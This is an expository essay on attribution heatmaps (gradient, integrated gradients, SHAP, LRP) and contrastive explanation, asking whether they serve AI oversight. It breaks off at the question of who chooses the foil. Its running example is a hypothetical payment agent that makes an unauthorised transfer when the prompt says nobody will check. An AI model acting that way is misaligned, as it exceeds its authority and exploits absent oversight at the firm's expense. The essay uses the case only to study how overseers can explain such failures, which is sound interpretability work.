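# Are attribution heatmaps explanations of the kind AI oversight needs?

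## How attribution heatmaps are computed

An attribution heatmap is a coloured overlay on the input to an AI model. The colour of each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a prompt, represents a number that is meant to measure how much that part contributed to one output of the model. Researchers call the list of numbers an attribution. Several formulas can produce an attribution, and their results do not always agree. Four common ones are the gradient, integrated gradients, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation.

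For this purpose, a model is a function that takes a long row of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, or the coordinates that stand for each word) and returns a row of scores. An image classifier returns one score per label, and a language model returns one score for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. An attribution deals with only one of those scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define an attribution method as any mapping that takes a model f and an input x and returns one real number per feature of x. This definition is so permissive that a rule giving every feature zero would satisfy it, so what an attribution shows about the model depends on the particular formula.

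Some of the people who look at attribution heatmaps are overseers, such as a developer's safety team or a regulator, who must decide whether to trust a model, correct it or stop it. If an AI agent that handles a firm's payments makes a transfer nobody authorised, the overseer will ask why. A heatmap over the agent's prompt is quick to make and will highlight some words, but the overseer needs to know whether those words explain the transfer in a way they can act on. Philosophers of explanation supply three requirements for judging this. An explanation should answer a contrastive question (why this rather than that?), state what would change if someone intervened, and serve the purpose of whoever asked. We can apply these requirements only if we know what the numbers in a heatmap are, so this section first describes how they are computed.

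### The gradient

If the model is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, attribution is easy. The weight wᵢ is the amount by which the output moves per unit of feature i, and the product wᵢxᵢ is the amount of output that came from it. The features never interact, so there is little to argue about. A deep network is nothing like linear overall, but close to any one input it nearly is, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their maps on that fact. They replaced a label's score, in the neighbourhood of a given image, with the linear function that touches it there, and used that function's weights:

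wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the input x

Each derivative measures how fast the network's score would change if one input feature changed very slightly and the rest stayed the same. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, computes all the derivatives. The heatmap shows the size of each derivative without its sign (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels). Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large values to lie on the object in the picture. This held well enough for them to enter a 2013 object-location contest with a network that had never been trained on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had such training.

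A derivative measures the rate at which the output changes with a feature, but people reading a heatmap usually want to know each feature's share of the output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) propose distinguishing *sensitivity*, how much a change in the input changes the output, from *saliency*, the marginal effect of each input word on the prediction. A model can be very sensitive at some position in a sentence even when the word there contributes little. The simplest way to turn the rate into something like a share is to multiply the gradient by the feature's own value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is known as gradient × input.

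Both versions fail on functions that flatten out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it is the model's only feature and is responsible for the whole output.

### Baselines, completeness and integrated gradients

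To repair this, one has to say where the climb began. When people blame an outcome on a cause, Sundararajan and colleagues observe, they implicitly compare it with what happens in the cause's absence. An attribution method needs some stand-in for absence too, and the usual stand-in is a *baseline*: a reference input x′, or a set of them, against which to measure contributions. For images the customary baseline is an all-black picture. With a baseline in hand one can ask for *completeness*, which requires the scores to add up to the whole difference in output:

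φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the total, but it does not constrain how the total is divided among the features.

Integrated gradients settle the split by taking a walk. Start at the baseline and move in a straight line to the input, measure the gradient at every point on the way, average it, and multiply by the distance the feature has travelled:

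IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point of the walk, the output's rate of change is the sum over features of gradient times distance, and adding up a rate of change over the whole walk gives the total change. On the function that flattened out, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the feature scores 1, as it should. **An integrated-gradients score reports how much of the change in output between baseline and input builds up through this feature when all the features move from one to the other together, in a straight line.**

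Any smooth path from baseline to input, not only the straight line, gives scores that satisfy completeness, but different paths divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in both input and baseline. Economists already knew the resulting formula as Aumann–Shapley, a rule for sharing the cost of a project among the parties who use it.

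In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the right total and taking more steps if they don't.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues want the model's score there to be near zero and the baseline itself to contain no signal. The second condition is needed because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is exactly zero, and attributions measured from that picture would carry traces of the alteration. With a black image, a natural candidate for the baseline, any black pixel in the input scores zero because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). This happens even if the network is responding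 to darkness in that spot.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes alternative baselines such as the average training image, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, a blurred copy of the input image, or an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. It also reports a finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that switching from the zero baseline to the mean can reverse the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

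### Shapley values and SHAP

A different tradition gets to a split without any path. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed jointly. Treat the features as players, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S are present. Shapley's formula for feature i, out of n, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

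with the sum running over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| standing for the number of features in S. The second bracket is the jump in output when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction in front looks forbidding but is only a probability. Line the features up in random order, and it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i. **A Shapley value reports the average jump in the output when this feature arrives, over every order in which the features could arrive.**

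Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized attribution by Shapley values under the name SHAP, now the best-known attribution method. They noticed that six existing methods all approximate the model around one input with the same kind of formula, a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature present. They then proved that the Shapley values are the only such amounts that meet three conditions. The amounts plus the constant must equal the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get zero. And if a change to the model raises a feature's contribution or leaves it the same, whatever the other features are doing, that feature's amount must not fall.

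The theorem determines the scores once v is chosen, but it doesn't determine v. That choice is needed because a neural network has no setting for "feature absent". One option is to give absent features their baseline values. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the expected output given only the features in S. The starting point is then the average output over a population of inputs, called the base value, and the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and that average. Because these expectations are hard to calculate, they propose approximating them as if the features were independent, which amounts to filling in absent features with values drawn from other inputs, regardless of the values of the features in S.

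The two quantities differ when features are correlated, and specialists disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the gap-filling version for almost every use, because using the expectation given known features confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer that expectation, at least for risk management, because gap-filling tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

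Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, because the calculation requires the model's output on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's practical method, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. If the sample included every subset, the regression would return the exact Shapley values.

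Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different attributions even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it alone determines the output and integrated gradients give it the full attribution of 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the minimum stays at zero until both features have changed from the baseline to their actual values. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

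### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The last of the four methods works backward through the network's wiring. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output f(x), call that amount *relevance*, and divide it among the neurons one layer down, then among the neurons below those, until it reaches the input. The governing idea is conservation: at every layer the relevances should add up to f(x). The simplest rule divides a neuron's relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what each fed in:

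Rᵢ = ( aᵢwᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖ ) × R

where aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢ the weight on its connection.

Take one neuron whose two inputs have activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2. The inputs feed in 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2, so the neuron's output is 4. If this is the output of the whole network, R is also 4. The inputs then receive (6/4) × 4 = 6 and (−2/4) × 4 = −2. The relevances add up to 4, and the minus sign marks the input that pushed the output down. Had the neuron sat deeper in the network and received a relevance of only 2, its inputs would have got 3 and −1. **An LRP score reports how much of the output ends up at this feature when a fixed rule divides each neuron's amount among its inputs, layer by layer.**

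The rule needs adjusting before it can be used on a real network. If the inputs had contributed 6 and −5.9, the total would be 0.1, and for each unit of relevance the inputs would receive 60 and −59. A common remedy adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which makes these values smaller but loses some relevance. With ε = 1, the original neuron passes down 4.8 and −1.6, and 0.8 is lost. Another family of rules handles positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) writes this family with two parameters, α for the positive side and β for the negative, where α − β = 1. The original neuron then passes down 4 and 0 for α = 1, and 8 and −4 for α = 2.

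All of these except the ε version conserve the total exactly, so conservation alone doesn't determine which one to use. Bach and colleagues make the same point, defining LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can meet while giving different answers.

Bach and colleagues point out that LRP requires no second input as a baseline, and it divides f(x) itself, not a difference. Lundberg and Lee still interpret LRP as a comparison, with every neuron's reference value set to zero. The neuron above is consistent with their interpretation. Its gradient is (3, −2) and its input is (2, 1), so gradient × input gives (6, −2), the same result as LRP. Sarpong and Commey cite a general result of this kind, due to Ancona and colleagues, which holds when LRP uses the ε rule throughout a network that has no bias terms. Bias terms are constants that networks add to a neuron's total, and they matter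 a good deal here.

### An unauthorised transfer, scored by hand

Suppose the payment agent's score for making an unauthorised transfer is

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ is 1 if the prompt says nobody will check and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the prompt gives access to an account. A real agent's score would depend on thousands of features in a far messier way, but this one is small enough to calculate completely. The score is 1 when both statements are in the prompt and 0 in the three other cases. The overseer is looking at the prompt that contained both, x = (1, 1), and takes as baseline the prompt that contained neither, (0, 0).

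The **gradient** is (1, 1) because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive at this input, so the output rises one for one with either feature. Gradient × input is also (1, 1), which sums to 2, although the output is 1.

For **integrated gradients**, the path from baseline to input passes through the points (α, α), where f = max(0, 2α − 1). The gradient is (0, 0) until α = ½ and (1, 1) after that, so its average along the path is ½ for each feature. Each feature changes by 1 along the path, so the scores are (½, ½). Approximating the average with too few steps would give inaccurate scores. For example, five evenly spaced steps, with the last one at the input, give 0.6 for each feature, and the error is detectable because the scores total 1.2 instead of 1.

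**Shapley values** average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If "nobody will check" is added first, the output stays at 0, and adding account access then raises it to 1. In the other order, account access adds 0 and "nobody will check" adds 1. The averages are therefore (½, ½).

Both answers satisfy completeness, and they agree for this input. Some quite different functions would give the same scores, which matters when the scores are used to draw conclusions about other prompts. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the overseer instead uses the baseline (1, 0), a prompt that already says nobody will check but gives no access, then x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input. It therefore scores 0 under either formula, and account access gets the entire 1, even though the agent and its output have not changed.

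SHAP's population baseline changes the scores again. If each statement appears in half of the firm's ordinary prompts, independently of the other, the average output is ¼, because only one prompt in four has both. Knowing that one statement is present raises the expected output to ½, and knowing that both are present raises it to 1. A statement therefore adds ¼ if it is considered first and ½ if it is considered second, so each scores ⅜, the average of the two. The scores sum to ¾, the amount by which this prompt's output exceeds the average.

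Suppose we add a third statement, "the office is closed", which the agent ignores but which appears in exactly those prompts that say nobody will check. If the overseer fills gaps with values drawn independently, the new statement scores 0 and the others still score ⅜ each. If the overseer uses the expected output given the known features, the new statement and "nobody will check" each score ⅙, and account access scores 5/12. The ignored statement gets a score because anyone who reads that the office is closed can infer that nobody will check, and should expect a higher output. Both versions are called SHAP, so a heatmap that highlights "the office is closed" could be correct by its own definition even though those words have no effect on the agent.

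In **LRP**, the scores depend on how the bias is treated. The transfer function is a single neuron with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. If the denominator includes the bias, as Bach and colleagues have it for networks with biases, the total is 1 and each input receives (1/1) × 1 = 1, so the scores (1, 1) add up to 2. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs together receive R × (1 − b/z), where R is the neuron's relevance, b its bias and z its total, so here the bias adds an extra unit of relevance. They suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if necessary. Spreading the −1 equally brings the scores to (½, ½).

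LRP also depends on how the function is built. One can write the same f with two extra neurons, as

f = max(0, x₁ − max(0, 1 − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − 1))

This gives exactly the same output as before for every possible input. But at (1, 1) both inner neurons output zero, so they receive no relevance and pass none down to x₂. The scores are now (1, 0), with all the relevance on "nobody will check" and none on account access, even though the function is identical to the one that gave (1, 1).

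Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason and give their own example. They argue that two networks which compute the same function should get the same attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients meets this condition because a gradient depends only on the function. Sarpong and Commey accept that LRP's standard rules also meet it on certain kinds of network, but the rewired transfer function uses LRP's simplest rule, so this cannot be true of many networks. Someone who wants to know about the mechanism and not just the function might reasonably reply that different wiring should get different scores, but that would mean LRP measures something different from the other formulas.

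### What the user has to choose

The hand calculation has correctly produced five different attributions for one output of one function: (1, 1), (½, ½), (0, 1), (⅜, ⅜) and (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey try to organize such differences with a taxonomy that sorts the methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a backward rule conserves. The choice of nearby inputs matters most for a family of methods not worked through above, in which the analyst alters the input many times and observes the output. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the outputs on these altered inputs.

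The taxonomy's central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that a study should report its assumptions along with its heatmap. When two methods disagree about an output, their disagreement is therefore informative about the model only to the extent that they share the same settings. Krishna and colleagues, whom the taxonomy cites, measured disagreement between methods in practice. Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two attributions for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they put the features in the same order.

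How much the choice of method matters depends on how curved the model is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this for smooth models and any attribution method that meets three conditions: it is complete for a given baseline, it gives a score of zero to features the model never uses, and its scores add when models add. Under these conditions, the attribution equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds stably to small changes in the model, the size of the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods give the same result. The transfer function has a sharp corner where curvature has no upper limit, so the bound does not limit the remainder there. This corner is why the gradient is 1 but the integrated gradient is ½.

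None of these definitions contains the word "important". In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out that attribution methods describe mathematical properties of the model's decision function, and that people who interpret those properties as, for example, "feature importance" need to justify that interpretation. Theorems, including some negative results, partly determine how far any justification can go.

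### From pixels to prompts

The same formulas apply to text, but a language model represents each token as a vector with many coordinates, its *embedding*, and the formulas return a score for every coordinate. Bastings and Filippova describe the usual ways to combine these into one score per token. Sensitivity is the length of the gradient vector. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient and the embedding coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Integrated gradients does the same with the averaged gradient and the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline's. The baseline can be all zeros or a sequence of the placeholder tokens that some models use for a blank. An all-zero baseline doesn't correspond to any real text, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the natural limit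 of unimportance.

Each output token has its own heatmap. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a system translating "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the score for "und" came from "and", and most of the score for "morgen" came from "morning". An agent's transfer instruction might contain dozens of tokens, so the analyst must either look at dozens of heatmaps or first combine the tokens' scores into one number. Long prompts are also a problem for Shapley values, which can't be calculated exactly for a prompt of a thousand tokens. The analyst has to sample subsets or treat whole sentences as single features.

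Much of the recent technical work concerns LRP, because its original rules don't work for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer moves information between tokens by *attention*. For each token, it computes weights over other tokens and adds up their contents in those proportions. Attention multiplies the weights by the contents, and both depend on the input, so the simple rule for dividing a weighted sum no longer determines how much credit each should get. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needed new rules for these products and for the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector. Some early versions also left out the blocks that process each token separately between rounds of attention.

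Attribution methods handle attention in two main ways. One treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the contents. *Playing the Network Backward* does this and states that the result explains the network given the attention pattern that occurred. If "nobody will check" mattered by redirecting the agent's attention towards the account details, such a heatmap would leave out that effect. The other way, a method called AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

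By 2026 other work was building on AttnLRP. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models, not language models, using a single backward pass with modified derivatives and multiplying the result by the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP's rules to the record of elementary operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so the method isn't tied to one architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's scores for individual tokens while the model is running, to reduce false statements by models that take in both images and text. The paper leaves bias terms out of the scores because they are constant and carry no information specific to the input. The same is true of the bias in the transfer function, but that bias is the only reason the agent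 needs both statements before it will act.

Developers have begun to use attributions for more than visual inspection. *Playing the Network Backward* lists recent uses including correcting vision models that rely on irrelevant cues, steering a language model's output towards its instructions or supplied evidence, and identifying which attention components retrieve facts from the prompt and which draw on what the model learned in training. In this last use, the scores are assigned to parts of the model rather than to words.

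## Contrastive explanation of a model's output

Every formula described so far divides up the model's score for one output. An overseer looking into the payment agent's unauthorised transfer probably wants to compare two outputs and find out why the agent transferred the money rather than asking the user first. A heatmap for "transfer" highlights the words that raised the score for transferring. Some of those words may have raised the score for asking just as much, in which case they don't help answer the overseer's question. This problem is older than heatmaps, and philosophers of explanation have a good account of it.

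### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so we can't judge the explanation until we know the question. In his example, a guest at a French country house complains that a tower's long shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year, and the height, the sun and the laws of trigonometry determine the shadow's length. Later that night, a maid tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a woman he loved on that spot. She says he made the tower that high to keep a vow that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The geometry is the same in both versions,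 but the maid uses the shadow to explain the tower's height rather than the reverse.

Van Fraassen accounts for such cases by breaking a why-question into three parts. The *topic* is the fact that the asker wants explained. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives, including the topic, of which the asker takes only the topic to be true. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as a reason, such as an earlier event or a purpose. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "rather than the pear", and "Eve offered him an apple" is then a good answer. It can also mean "rather than refuse it", in which case we want to know his motives.

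One test of an answer is how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and an answer can do this even if it makes the topic less probable. In van Fraassen's example, ten possible outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.090, but it lowers the probabilities of the other nine to almost zero, so it still explains why that outcome occurred rather than one of the others.

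The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that explaining why one thing happened rather than another usually means citing a cause of what happened that has no counterpart on the side of the foil, the alternative that did not happen. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford didn't invite him. If both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his trip, but it would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford.

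Lipton also describes why this matters for fixing a fault. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes would include many that also make the car run, and removing one of those might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is much more likely to lead to the fault.

Miller (2017) brought these ideas to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. Miller concludes that people asking why something happened nearly always have a foil in mind, even when they don't mention it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Miller therefore distinguishes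 attributing an outcome to causes from explaining it, and thinks much work on explainable AI only attributes.

### The baseline is not the foil

A heatmap already involves one contrast, so it is easy to overlook that another is missing. Integrated gradients and SHAP compare the input with a baseline, and their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). They therefore compare one output across two inputs, such as the score for "transfer" on this prompt and on a blank one. The overseer wants to compare two outputs on the same input. Miller warns more generally against confusing an alternative to a cause, which we imagine to see whether the cause mattered, with an alternative to the outcome, which is the only one of the two that is a foil.

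The baseline is a conventional choice, such as a black image, a row of zeros or an average over the data. Even for a contrast between inputs, it isn't always a sensible comparison. Miller quotes Lipton's requirement that the two sides of a contrast have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out, but a photograph of a dog has very little in common with a black rectangle.

No such convention supplies the foil. If the analyst attributes the raw score for "transfer", no other output enters the calculation. If the analyst attributes its probability instead, other outputs do enter, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but the foil is then all the other possible outputs combined. Miller reports Lipton's argument that explaining "why P rather than not-P" requires all the causes of P. That is no easier than explaining P without a foil.

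An input heatmap also fixes van Fraassen's relevance relation regardless of what the overseer wants to know, because it can score only parts of the input. An overseer who asks what aim the transfer served will therefore get a list of words from the input.

### Two words and three actions

Suppose the agent scores each action by starting from zero and adding a fixed amount for each word in the prompt. The word "invoice" adds 2 to the score for "transfer" and 2 to the score for "ask the user first". The word "urgent" adds 0.5 to "transfer" and nothing to "ask the user first". With both words in the prompt, "transfer" gets 2.5 and "ask the user first" gets 2, so the agent transfers the money.

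The plain heatmap for "transfer" gives "invoice" 2 and "urgent" 0.5. An overseer would conclude that the transfer was mainly due to the invoice. Now attribute the *difference* between the two scores:

f(transfer) − f(ask) = (2 − 2) × invoice + (0.5 − 0) × urgent

In the contrastive heatmap, "invoice" gets 0 and "urgent" gets 0.5. The invoice made the agent more likely to act, but it didn't affect whether the agent transferred or asked. The heatmap shows "urgent" as the only reason for transferring rather than asking, which is correct in this model.

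The difference between two scores is also the logarithm of the odds of one output over the other, because language models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. "Urgent" multiplies the odds of transferring over asking by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and "invoice" doesn't change them.

Using the probability of "transfer" instead of its raw score would not have solved the problem. If we add a third action, "do nothing", whose score stays at 0, the probability of "transfer" is 0.59. It falls to 0.45 without "invoice" and to 0.47 without "urgent", so removing "invoice" still has a slightly larger effect. This is because "invoice" is the main reason for transferring rather than *doing nothing*, with score differences of 2 for "invoice" and 0.5 for "urgent". Both contrastive heatmaps are correct, though they rank the words in opposite orders.

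A plain heatmap can even give a word's influence the wrong sign for the overseer's purposes. Suppose the prompt also contains the word "offline", because the user is away, and this word subtracts 1 from the raw score for "transfer" and 3 from the raw score for "ask". The plain heatmap gives the word a score of −1, which counts against the transfer. The contrastive heatmap gives it −1 − (−3) = 2, which makes it the strongest reason for transferring rather than asking. The word lowers the score for asking more than the score for transferring, so the probability of a transfer rises from 0.59 to 0.77. Lipton leaves open what to do when there are several differences and some favor opposite outcomes. A contrastive heatmap improves on his account here by giving each difference a signed score.

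Existing attribution methods can do this. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for the difference between two outputs is the difference between their attributions. An analyst with signed heatmaps for both outputs, measured from the same baseline, can subtract one from the other. Someone who only sees the two pictures side by side usually can't, especially if the software has dropped the signs or rescaled each picture to its own largest score. Miller makes a related complaint about earlier AI systems that answered contrastive questions with two complete explanations and left the user to find the difference.

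### Contrastive heatmaps for language models

Researchers have been building contrastive attributions for text since at least 2021. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) removed a candidate factor from a classifier's input, such as a stretch of text or a concept like gender, and projected the model's internal representation onto the part that separates the predicted class from a chosen foil. They then measured how the removal changed the probabilities of those two classes.

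A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of a few classes, so the choice of foil matters more. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but this doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig instead took the gradient of the difference between the predicted token's score and the foil's. By this measure, "dog" raises the score of "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raises it relative to "walking". They made the same change to a method that erases each word in turn and records how much the output changes.

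To test these heatmaps, they used pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good heatmap for that contrast should highlight "teenagers". Across twelve kinds of grammatical contrast in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive heatmaps matched the known evidence better overall than plain heatmaps, which did not always beat random numbers.

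The benefit to people was much smaller. Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability, and collected 4,000 answers. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the students saw | Correct guesses, all cases | Correct guesses, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input, plain | 64.0% | 49.8% |
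| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Contrast added about one and a half percentage points, a statistically significant but not large gain. The last column is more relevant to oversight. When the model had made a mistake, students with a contrastive heatmap did barely better than chance.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested contrastive attribution on failures from standard benchmarks, including one whose prompts averaged over 12,000 tokens. They applied AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, to the score difference between the wrong token a model produced and a better one. In one case, they told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write a travel itinerary without commas, and it produced a comma where "and" would have worked.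 In the heatmap comparing the comma with "and", the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, which suggests that the prohibition had little effect. In a larger model of the same family, the same word counted clearly against the comma.

For instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, Tan and colleagues judged that they could tell what had gone wrong from the input heatmap alone in most of the cases they analysed. For mathematics, they could not explain many failures even after tracing relevance through the model's layers. One model wrote a 0 instead of a 1 while computing a power, and no word in the prompt is responsible for an arithmetic slip like that. These judgements come from people reading heatmaps, though two of the researchers checked them independently.

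Tan and colleagues also analysed only a minority of failures, because each one needed a suitable foil. Four language models proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals. Substituting the foil for that token had to lead the model to a correct answer, and the model had to have preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. Only 17% of failures on the agent benchmark and 41% on the mathematics benchmark met these conditions, and about one in five did across all four benchmarks. Looser conditions would have let in more cases, but with foils that don't lead to a correct answer.

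### A scorecard for contrastive image maps

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make the question an explicit part of the method. They sort image heatmaps by whether the question has a foil and whether it concerns a single label or a group of labels. The same photograph should get separate heatmaps for "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?", "Why car?" and "Why car and not truck?" For methods with no contrastive version, they explain the difference between the two labels' scores, as in the payment example.

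They then propose four measures of faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap matches what the model computes. The measure for a contrast between two labels uses the heatmap of what favours the foil over the predicted label. They black out the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels, then two tenths, and so on up to nine tenths, and record how far the predicted label stays ahead of the foil each time. If the heatmap correctly marks the pixels that favour the foil, removing them should keep that lead large.

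The experiments covered four network architectures and three image datasets. They tested five methods on each of two kinds of network, with one method common to both. This was Iterated Integrated Attributions, which averages gradients along paths through several layers of the network, and it came first throughout. For the ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet dataset, it scored 25.1 on the two-label contrast, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM, a popular method based on the network's last layers of image features. SHAP scored 15.9 and integrated gradients 13.5, and these two ranked lowest on every convolutional network tested. So an analyst can ask the right question and still get a comparatively poor answer, depending on the method.

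The ranking calls for caution, partly because three of the four researchers helped develop the winning method. That method came only third on an older contrastive measure, which the researchers take as evidence against the measure. More importantly, the comparison included only methods already adapted to the question, with no plain heatmaps as a control, so we can't tell from the results how much the adaptation helped. Elisha and colleagues also infer from the higher scores on group questions that groups are easier to explain than single labels, but the four measures average different quantities, so their sizes aren't really comparable.

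Contrasting a label with a whole group brings a further complication, because the general recipe subtracts the *sum* of the other labels' scores. To explain "sports car and not other cars", it subtracts the scores of nine other car labels. A wheel that adds 1 to the score of every kind of car would then get 1 − 9 = −8, as if it were strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average would give 0, which is what a feature common to all cars should get.

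### Does every explanation need a foil?

Not everyone accepts that an explanation needs a contrast. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) gives the example of a person who asks why a model made a certain prediction about them, with no alternative in mind. If the model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with a few variables, describing the formula answers the question completely. Even telling the person which input the model used partly explains the prediction without a contrast. Miller also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber recognise "plain fact" questions, which people tend to ask out of curiosity. Answering them requires tracing an unbroken chain of causes.

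Räz is right that these questions are legitimate, but a plain heatmap doesn't answer them well either. For the linear agent, a complete answer would be a table of what each word adds to each action, from which a reader could work out every contrast. The heatmap for "transfer" is only one column of that table. A deep network's heatmap contains less information, since quite different functions can produce the same heatmap.

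Another argument from Räz is more useful to an overseer. A foil narrows the question and can exclude what needs explaining. Someone refused a loan might ask which small change in their application would have reversed the decision. That question holds the model fixed, but the problem may be that the lender should have used a different model. Räz therefore wants contrasts between models and between datasets as well as between inputs.

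Attribution can handle some of these contrasts. Tan and colleagues took failures of their smallest model and computed heatmaps for the same pairs of tokens in two larger ones. The words of the instruction had come to count against the wrong token where the larger models got the answer right, but the attribution scores had hardly changed where they still got it wrong. A contrast between training datasets is harder, because an input heatmap scores only parts of the input, not training examples.

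### Who chooses the foil

Heatmaps' lack of a foil can largely be fixed, because subtracting the foil's score from the output's score is easy. Choosing the foil is difficult. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls this choice "non-trivial" even for classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels.

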